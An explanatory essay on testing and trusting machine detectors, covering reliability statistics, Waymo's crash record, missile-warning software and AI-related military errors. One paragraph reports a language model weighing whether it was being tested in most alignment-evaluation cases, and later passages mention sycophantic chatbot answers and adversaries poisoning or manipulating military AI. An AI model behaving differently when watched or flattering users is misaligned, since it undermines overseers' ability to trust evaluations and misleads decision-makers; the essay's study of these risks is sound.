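How much practice radiologists lose depends on how the machine divides the cases. In Verboom's study, cancer was about as common among the examinations left to radiologists (8.6 per thousand) as among those the machine decided (9.8 per thousand). The radiologists would still have read 62% of all examinations but seen about 40% fewer cancers. CoDoC's two-thirds cut in readings would take away more practice, unless the programme employed fewer radiologists and each read as many images as before. An operator waiting for a missile attack gets no practice on real cases under any arrangement,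 and depends on exercises.

The newer methods could make the problem worse. Mou's system sends a person fewer cases when it detects a drop in their accuracy. This is sensible if the person is tired, because rest restores accuracy. But if the cause is lack of practice, fewer cases will lower accuracy further, and the system will then send even fewer. In the worked example, a doctor who declined from A's level to B's would see only cases between 3.9% and 5.6%, instead of every case between 1.9% and 14.3%. Neither Mou and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues model skill that fades from disuse.

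Zhang's method lets the designer set a minimum as well as a maximum share of cases for the person. These limits were meant to control workload, but the minimum could also keep the person in practice. Part of that minimum could be randomly chosen routine cases. In Verboom's scheme, returning one in ten of the machine's examinations to radiologists would reduce the saving in work from 38% to about 34%. Those readings would also show whether the machine was still accurate on the cases it rated as certain, which can't be checked if the system learns only from the cases it hands over.

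## How much testing is enough, and what driverless cars show

People who recheck a random sample of a machine's decisions will take longer to find a rare fault than a common one. The time needed can be estimated with simple arithmetic, and for an alarm that must almost never be false, it is often longer than anyone can wait. Driverless cars once seemed to face the same problem, but they have now driven far enough to settle part of the question.

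### The rule of three

Suppose that a detector has the same small probability of failure, *p*, in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If some value of *p* makes this probability less than 5%, a tester who has just seen *n* clean trials can reasonably reject that value. The probability reaches 5% when *np* = ln 20, or about 3. So after *n* trials with no failures, the tester can state with 95% confidence that

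*p* < 3 ÷ *n*

If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, the limit after 300 trials without a failure is 1%. One failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

A government might want a missile-warning system that falsely reports an attack no more than once in 100 years. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 a year would take 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 years of operation without a false report. The imaginary reliable system in Petrov's case, with one false alarm in 100,000 nights, would need about 820 years without one. The real system, Oko, had been in full service for about a year when it raised the false alarm of 1983. A first year without any false alarms would have ruled out only rates above three a year.

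Running several copies at once does little to shorten the wait. Ten computers that take data from the same satellite would all receive the same reflected sunlight, so a clean year from all ten would provide little more evidence than a clean year from one. Counting every second as a separate trial has the same flaw, because conditions hardly change from one second to the next.

### Why tests alone cannot show very low failure rates

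In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

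Butler and Finelli also tried to extrapolate from the bugs testers had already found in six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Their formula gives shorter testing times for systems that make few decisions. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run ten inputs a second, they would wait only about 16 months for a failure at the target rate. But they would also need a huge supply of realistic inputs, with a correct answer for each.

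Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should estimate the chance of a further *t* clean hours as

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of another billion.

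Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining other kinds of evidence would raise confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. If a team's last ten products all met the target, the same approach gives its next product an 11 in 12 chance of doing so, far too low for a system on which many lives depend. Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second program is not an independent check.

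People have since cited Littlewood and Strigini as having set a numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny this and explain that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the program that checks the results could be trusted.

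### Adding what engineers already know

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the rule of three to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Showing a death rate 20% lower than human drivers', allowing for some deaths during testing, would take about 5 billion miles.

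This calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes that knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. For everything else, the method uses the least favourable assumptions that fit that belief.

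Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. The least favourable assumption is that a car that misses the goal is only just worse than a human driver, since that is the hardest fault to detect. The likelihood ratio of *n* clean miles, in favour of the safe car, is then about

e^(*n* × (human death rate − goal))

An assessor with 90% prior confidence starts from odds of 9 to 1, and the 95% target corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Closing that gap takes a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, for which 69 million miles are enough. An assessor with 10% prior confidence starts from odds of 1 to 9 and needs a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

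A strong prior saves about 200 million miles compared with RAND's figure, and a weak one adds about as many. The saving is justified only if there are good reasons for the 90%, and one death would more than cancel it. By the same method, a death would raise the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the requirement without a prior would rise from 275 million to 435 million. The increase is so large because the worst case assumes that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect, which makes a death strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it. No number of miles without a death can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor gave no grounds for believing one.

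### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven nearly RAND's 275 million miles. Its results published in September 2026 cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. The table compares the number of crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same places. The figures are derived from the differences and percentages that Waymo reports. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but treat the human crash rate as exact.

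| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For injury crashes with pedestrians, the numbers were 7 and 93, and for rear-end crashes, they were 88 and 169. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over being hit from behind.

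Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, and even a record of no deaths would fall just short of RAND's test. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

### How to count human crashes

Waymo's crash reductions depend on an estimate of how often human drivers crash. The company started from police records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. It also raised the injury crash rate for human drivers, because they fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report all of its own to the federal government.

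*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The researchers read the federal report on each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The rate of these crashes was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), or 68% lower.

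Results for rarer types of crash were much less certain. Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, though chance could explain the second figure. Waymo cars had only three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an uncertainty interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later, larger data set shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

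Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 across the wider urban area, without adjusting for unreported crashes or for where in the city the cars drive. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the first figure and 47% below the second. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, but its crash rate is lower than both.

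Some critics think the evidence depends too much on Waymo. The journalist David Zipper argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) that nobody yet knew. Gizmodo pointed out that Waymo supplies much of the data and that its employees co-wrote much of the research. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the raw data are public. Timothy Lee, a journalist it interviewed, could think of nothing obvious that Waymo was holding back, but he agreed that outsiders should do more of the analysis. IIHS has since done some of that analysis, though it still relied on Waymo's count of its own miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage, and its results support the same conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)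 explains that outsiders cannot calculate other companies' crash rates because those companies publish no mileage.

Gizmodo also objected that Waymo drove mainly on city streets until November 2025, while about a quarter of human driving takes place on highways. The comparisons leave out human crashes on freeways, so the objection doesn't undermine them, but they apply only to city streets.

Another objection is that average human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. The safety researcher Phil Koopman would instead compare the cars with a "careful and competent" driver, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*. That is a fair standard for whether a car is good enough, but Waymo notes that nobody records how many miles attentive people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since 31 of the 64 cars in the IIHS sample had nobody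 inside to be hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, though, because airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by as much as injuries.

A good average crash rate can also hide a specific fault, because the fault may hardly affect the rate until it kills someone. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes a software problem that could make Waymo cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo issued a recall, but officials in Austin reported further incidents after an earlier software update. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after some had entered closed freeway construction areas.

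### What does not carry over to attack warning

Driverless cars are tested in ordinary traffic every day, but an attack-warning system may never encounter a real attack. By the rule of three, showing that the system misses fewer than 1% of attacks would require 300 real attacks with no misses. Test launches provide real missiles to track, but they seldom resemble a large surprise attack.

An enemy would also search for a warning system's weaknesses, which other drivers have no reason to do with a Waymo car. Suppose a detector misses one of every 1,000 kinds of attack. A test on randomly chosen kinds would give it a hit rate of about 99.9%, but an enemy who found a kind it misses could use that kind every time. The rule of three would then be unreliable, because it assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases.

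Engineers can simulate as many attacks as they like, but more runs won't reveal what the simulator leaves out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it leaves out something that would make the detector fail, as a simulator built before 1983 might have left out sunlight reflected from high clouds. Then even a billion runs without an error could not raise justified confidence in the detector much above 95%.

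Software updates also weaken a record, because the next version may contain new faults. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many clean miles the next version must drive after the first has completed the 69 million it needed. If the assessor is 99% sure that the next version is no worse, it needs another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first version did, because nobody has given separate reasons to think it meets the design goal.

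A change of surroundings has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

Waymo combines 271 million miles from many software releases because each release alone would have too few crashes to analyse. The total is good evidence about the service so far and about how the company approves releases, but weaker evidence about the next release. A warning system has no comparable crash data that could reveal a bad update.

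### Tests that mislead

Even a test with many cases can be misleading if the seller chooses which results to report after seeing them. Suppose a buyer requires 85% accuracy, and the seller's detector is actually 80% accurate. On a test of 100 cases, it has about a 13% chance of scoring 85 or more by luck. If the seller tries ten separate test sets and reports only the best result, the chance rises to about 75%.

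Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, propose that developers of detectors for hostile drones register their research design in advance, including the data they will use and how they will measure performance, and register later updates too. Janssens and Middeldorp give two invented cases of what could go wrong. In the first, a start-up wins a contract with a radar detector trained only on fixed-wing drones, and the detector misses one with rotors. In the second, an army demands 85% accuracy, and an employee of the manufacturer manipulates the data to reach it. The army needs the manufacturer's permission to see the research design, and the manufacturer refuses, citing trade secrets.

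Registration would have helped in the first case if someone working for the buyer had read the design and thought of rotors. It would not stop an employee from falsifying results, and to prevent that the buyer needs test data that the manufacturer has never seen. In medicine, for example, the plan for Bayesian Health's sepsis detector set a target of 80% in advance, so readers of the FDA's summary can see that the device missed it.

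Records from actual use can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record failures without distinguishing false alarms from misses. An assessor who tries to interpret such logs cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic estimate. The right label may also be uncertain. If a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking. Similarly, if a missile battery destroys an approaching aircraft, someone has to work out what the aircraft would have done.

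A high score on a single try can hide inconsistent answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

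A detector that is right 97% of the time may fail on the same cases every time or on different ones. If its errors were random, it would get only 74% of cases right ten times in a row. A conventional image detector usually gives the same answer to an identical image, so repeating the image doesn't show how reliably it handles that case. A tester should instead shift the camera slightly, change the light or turn the object, and pass the detector on a case only if it gets every version right. This matters most for weapons, because an attacker can choose the version that the detector misses.

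Language models raise a further difficulty because they can recognize signs that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use, though it doesn't show that the model would have behaved differently there. A simple image classifier doesn't have this problem because it applies the same calculation to every image. To test a language model that analyses warning data, testers could use recorded inputs from ordinary working days, or run the model silently alongside the people doing the job.

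### Evidence from inside the network

Interpretability research studies a network's internal activity to find out how it reaches its answers. In principle, it could reveal that a detector depends on an irrelevant feature, such as the make of an X-ray machine, before a test happens to include a case where that matters.

Researchers cannot yet fully explain how a model works. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that this has proved difficult, and that his team has turned to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating models' internal activity into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

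An interpretability tool can be useful without being that reliable. Suppose it finds a dangerous shortcut in 60% of the networks that have one and wrongly reports a shortcut in 10% of those that don't. If engineers think a network has a 10% chance of containing a shortcut, a positive result raises that chance to 40%, which is a good reason to test further. A negative result lowers it only to about 5%. At present, interpretability is better suited to finding faults than to certifying that there are none.

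### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that the claim must be explicit because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a system is ready for the road, and treats its crash record as a later check on that process.

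Suppose the Baltimore County district wants to claim that a false alarm from its gun-detecting cameras will send armed police to a student less than once in ten years. At the 12 alerts a day assumed earlier, fewer than one alert in 43,800 could lead to that mistake. By the rule of three, testing the claim directly would take about 30 years of alerts without such a mistake.

The district could instead rely on two checks, a reviewer and then a police dispatcher, each letting through fewer than one false alarm in 210. If they failed independently, fewer than one in 44,000 would pass both. About 630 trials of each check without an error would support the one-in-210 rate, and the district could run them in a few months.

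The argument now depends almost entirely on the word "independently", because a reviewer and a dispatcher who look at the same misleading picture may make the same mistake. It also covers only the routes its writers thought of. At Kenwood the reviewers did their job, but the alert reached the police through a principal who was meant to receive it for information only.

Critics see a more general danger in asking people to argue that their own system is safe. The engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that this encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. An official British review in 2009 found this kind of failure behind the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

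Specialists also disagree about whether a safety case should contain probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini say some colleagues they respect consider putting numbers on design faults a waste of effort and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that any claim that one set of safety practices works better than another is a claim about how often accidents will happen. An explicit number also lets a reviewer see which assumption the conclusion depends on most. A buyer could then pay a separate team to try to disprove that assumption, and agree with the seller beforehand on which findings would take the system out of service.

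## Machine learning in missile warning and military intelligence

Some of the newest software that processes data from America's infrared warning satellites uses machine learning, unlike the hand-written systems of 1979 and 1980. The Pentagon also wants a system that would combine this data with radar, video and intelligence reports. It is asking for much more than is now in service, and most of the public evidence about both the existing and the proposed systems comes from the people who build or buy them.

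### Rejecting false missile tracks

Most objects the satellites track are not missiles. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that US Space Force personnel followed more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That would mean five or six real events a month.

A Space Force team proposed a learned filter called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It assesses dozens of features of each track, such as speed, motion and altitude, and uses past data to classify the track as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the filter removed 80% of the false ones without losing any real events.

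If the filter did as well in service, the 6,500 events would fall to about 1,300, and one in 240 would be real. Operators would receive a new track about every 33 minutes instead of every seven, giving them more time to examine each one.

The filter lost no real events in the trial, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many there were, which Sodders does not report. If the trial had the everyday mix of real and false tracks, only about 83 of its 100,000 tracks were real. By the rule of three, losing none of 83 is consistent with a filter that discards up to 3.6% of real events, or about two a year. With 10,000 real tracks, the upper limit would be 0.03%. In either case, none of the tracks came from a nuclear attack.

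Whether operators still see rejected tracks also matters. Sodders describes a filter that reduces how many false events operators see. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which is developing the software, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that it would mark a track as doubtful and still show it to an operator, who would decide. An operator can correct a wrong label, but can't catch the error if the software has removed a real missile from the screen. The Space Force could keep rejected tracks on a second list and have operators check a random sample.

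Northrop planned to deliver the filter in early 2025, but there has been no clear public confirmation that it entered service. A larger system has entered service. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted new missile-warning software from the company SciTec for use at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, as part of the FORGE programme. According to SciTec (2025), the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system more sensitive, so it detects stealthier threats sooner.

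Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, described the same delivery without mentioning AI or machine learning. The evidence that learned software already helps run American missile warning therefore comes mainly from its manufacturer. Neither announcement gives a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Those figures matter because, as Stengel pointed out, more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

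### The request for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine"

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, asked companies to propose a far more ambitious system, the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine." According to Military Times, it would combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor data, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. It should show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two.

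The system would produce "confidence-scored alerts" for workflows in which an analyst approves each step, a person supervises and can intervene, or other machines act on the alerts automatically. Companies had until 24 September to respond.

The time limit would make little difference to a president. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) gives a nuclear missile's flight time as eight to 35 minutes, so saving three seconds adds less than 1% to even the shortest warning. Those seconds matter more when the warning goes to an interceptor battery or another computer. An automated workflow needs very different thresholds for pointing a second radar at the track and for launching an interceptor. If the alarm is false, the first is nearly harmless, but the second could destroy a friendly aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003.

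Companies must show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems. Military Times does not mention a maximum false-alarm rate or a test of whether the confidence scores are calibrated. Without those requirements, a company could raise the number of threats detected by lowering the detection threshold.

Combining so many sources also risks counting evidence twice, for example if an intelligence report relies on the same satellite that feeds the system directly. Operators would still need to see each sensor's data separately, as officers could in 1980, because a single confidence score would hide the kind of disagreement between sensors that exposed that year's false warning.

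### A chatbot's error about a Chinese ship

The intelligence reports that go into such a system may contain an AI system's mistakes. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a serious case. In the spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

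Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports, citing CNN's sources, that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. They said the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

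Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had made a mistake. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Ynetnews cites four sources for the preparations. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four for the move to intercept the ship but only two for the detail about boarding.

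The second use of AI probably made the first error harder to notice. Officers have learned to treat the standard format as a sign of reliable work, because a human analyst normally weighs the sources before producing it. Once a chatbot can put any claim into that format in seconds, careless reports are almost as likely to have it as careful ones, so the format's likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

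CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The reason for the late check is also unclear. The safeguard worked, though dangerously late, if procedure required the check. But if someone just happened to have doubts, the next such error might go unnoticed. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and the whole account comes from anonymous sources.

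People stopped the operation, but only after the report had been accepted by people at every earlier stage. A second analyst could have read the manifest without seeing the chatbot's answer, and a label on the report could have shown that the identification came from a chatbot. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it.

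### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Early commentary blamed AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the opposite view from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. Later accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation are a reason to consider the origin of the error separately from the failure to catch it.

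The error began with old data, not with a learned detector mistaking the school for a barracks. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

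Planners then entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders choose and coordinate targets. The site became a recommended target for the first day of the war, when American forces hit more than 1,000. Maven helped cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for anyone to notice the mistake.

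Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Investigators do not know why, and Palantir said it was not responsible for identifying such problems. If the software did not check the age of a record, the absence of a warning was no evidence that the record was current (a likelihood ratio of 1). Staff who were reassured by that absence showed automation bias, even though the software had not given them any false information.

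Human checks had also weakened. The Pentagon had cut US Central Command's civilian harm prevention team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials could not tell whether a review would have saved the school. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

These accounts come from officials who asked not to be named, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In October 2026, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the full report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until the report is released, outsiders cannot judge how much Maven's speed or its users' expectations contributed.

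### The case for and against learned warning

Stengel argues that machine learning has become critical for missile warning operators because better sensors keep producing more tracks. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Rana Agahi (2026) of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, describes further benefits. A program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles. It could also look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault, which would help because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

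Some of these checks do not need machine learning. A short written rule that compared each outgoing message with the sensor data could have caught the faulty chip of June 1980. Machine learning is more useful for gradual faults, such as a detector that slowly becomes too sensitive in one part of its view, because engineers may not be able to describe such faults in advance.

Signature matching also has difficulty with new weapons. Stengel says engineers will add other countries' new missiles to the training examples, but they can do this only after someone has observed one. A program that accepts only tracks resembling known missiles would reject the first launch of a new type. A safer program would reject only tracks that closely match known false alarms, and would send an operator any track that resembles neither those nor known missiles.

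An enemy could also exploit the filter. In a 2018 RAND Corporation study, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn reported that some of the experts they consulted expected adversaries to subvert military AI by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs. An attacker who knew which tracks the filter rejected could try to make a missile look like one of them. Producing false alarms is probably easier, and a long series of them could lead commanders to raise the threshold before a real attack.

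Agahi worries mainly that a program can correctly detect a launch but misinterpret it. In 1995, Russian radars correctly detected the launch of a Norwegian research rocket, but to judge whether it was an attack, officers needed to know about Norway's plans and about relations between Russia and the West. Agahi thinks AI systems may lack that understanding, and that officials under pressure may act on the systems' assessments anyway.

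Research on chatbots supports the concern about over-reliance. Defense One (2026) describes work from the Wharton business school in which users spent less and less time checking a language model's results and followed its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". The effect may be smaller among missile-warning crews, who train for their task and usually have other instruments, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

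Sankaran, a specialist in nuclear policy, argues that early warning is already so advanced that AI might add only small improvements in speed and quality. His argument was more persuasive in 2019 than it is now, given the number of false tracks the Space Force has since reported. But most of those false tracks never reach a president, so a filter that reduces operators' workload may do little to prevent the rare false alarm that does.

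The arguments on both sides are stronger for some tasks than for others. A track filter processes thousands of cases a month, and analysts can usually establish afterwards whether a missile flew, so its owners can measure false alarms and, more slowly, misses. A program that estimates whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war gets no such feedback, and the limits of testing that Littlewood and Strigini described fully apply to it.

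### Software that looks for signs of a false alarm

Sankaran proposes a different use of AI, an algorithm that could generate arguments during a nuclear alert that no attack is happening. Its developers would train it on earlier false alerts, and it would examine the alert from several perspectives beyond the technical data. He wants to give leaders an alternative explanation, as Petrov gave his superiors, when fear and procedure favour the alarming one.

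Sankaran also cites Leonard Perroots, an American general who in 1983 recommended against raising readiness when Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise. A presidential advisory board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". The board's description supports Sankaran's point that restraint can prevent disaster. But Perroots did not know why restraint was right, so an algorithm trained to copy decisions like his would learn to recommend restraint without learning the reasons for it.

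A model would have very few large false alarms to learn from, and their causes were as different as moonrise, a test program, a faulty chip and sunlight on clouds. A model trained on them could recognize a repetition but might not recognize a false alarm with a new cause. Adding the thousands of small false tracks to the training data would not solve this, because they mostly come from objects in the sensor's view and would not prepare a model for an error such as a simulated attack appearing on the wrong screen.

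That limitation could make the tool dangerous. Suppose the odds of a real attack after an alarm are 1 to 10. In tests, the algorithm has found a convincing innocent explanation in 95% of false alarms and 19% of simulated attacks. If it finds one for this alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.19 ÷ 0.95, or 1/5, and the odds fall to 1 to 50. If it finds none, the ratio is 0.81 ÷ 0.05, or about 16, and the odds rise to 1.6 to 1, so a program meant to encourage restraint would make an attack seem more likely than not.

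The rise is justified only if the algorithm recognizes new kinds of false alarm as often as familiar ones. If it explains only half of the false alarms with unfamiliar causes, the ratio is 0.81 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, and the odds of an attack should rise only to about 1 to 6. Operators would need to know beforehand that an unexplained alarm is weak evidence of an attack.

Sankaran's proposal is biased toward doubting warnings for a good reason, since starting a nuclear war by mistake would be worse than responding late to most attacks. But leaders can already account for that risk by demanding stronger evidence before they retaliate. If the software also slanted the evidence, they could not tell how much caution it had already added. A checklist written by engineers would be easier to inspect. It could cover whether a test is in progress, whether each sensor's raw data agree with the display, and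 whether the sun is in a position to cause reflections, and officers could verify each answer themselves.

### Fail-safe reviews

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams calls on every nuclear-armed country to conduct a fail-safe review of its nuclear weapons systems before AI spreads further through them. Such a review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic study of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authorization. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress required another in 2021.

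Williams argues that earlier reviews relied on three assumptions that may no longer hold: systems behave largely as designed, human judgement remains central, and engineers can test a technology adequately. She also objects to the usual focus on keeping a human in the loop. A leader who formally decides may have little real control if the assessment came from AI, or if AI has sped up events so much that nobody can keep up without it.

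Her approach fits the incidents of 2026 better than Sankaran's. The chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo was not part of any warning system, so an algorithm attached to the warning system would not have checked its output. A review could trace each kind of evidence from its source to the president and mark where AI alters it. It could also look for a single learned component that processes both satellite and radar data, because a fault there would mean the second sensor was no longer an independent check on the first.

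However, reviews are slow, and one that took a year might approve a version of FORGE that the Space Force had already replaced. SciTec planned four more major deliveries within two years and "continuously" released smaller improvements. A government could have reviewers set tests that each update must pass before use and specify a few kinds of change that would trigger a new review, such as a new source of training data. The findings would mostly be secret, so other countries would have to take the results on trust.

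### Training operators as handlers

Police forces and armies already depend on sniffer dogs, even though nobody can inspect how a dog reaches its judgement. A handler learns from repeated searches with hidden samples what the dog finds, what it misses and when it becomes unreliable. Warning crews could train with learned detectors in a similar way. Instructors would insert realistic simulated launches and known kinds of false alarm without telling the crew, who would record their own judgement before seeing the detector's.

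Exercises with simulated launches would give operators experience of misses, which ordinary work seldom provides. Twenty launches a month would add up to 240 a year, enough to notice a detector that misses one in 20 but not one that misses one in 1,000. The crew would have to repeat the exercises after each important update, since the new version may fail in different cases. Instructors would also need a secure way to keep simulated data off the live displays, where it appeared at NORAD in 1979.

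*Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile from the US military's media service, DVIDS, credits Sharks with beating an automated missile-reporting task every time, in both speed and accuracy. The profile doesn't give the number of attempts or describe how the automation works, so it is only anecdotal evidence. Sharks also keeps detailed logs. If every crew logged its disagreements with the software during ordinary shifts, and how each turned out, the Space Force could learn which operators improve on the software and in what conditions.

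In an experiment that Lisa Lit and colleagues published in 2011, dog handlers searched rooms that contained no target scent, after being told that certain marks showed its location. They reported more alerts at the marked places. An operator's expectations don't change a track filter's calculation, but they can affect a chatbot's answer through the wording of a question. According to a Princeton paper cited by Defense One, chatbots' agreeable replies give users false confidence and reinforce their existing views. An analyst who asks whether a cargo could be nuclear equipment may therefore get a different answer from one who asks what the cargo is, and training should include trying both questions.

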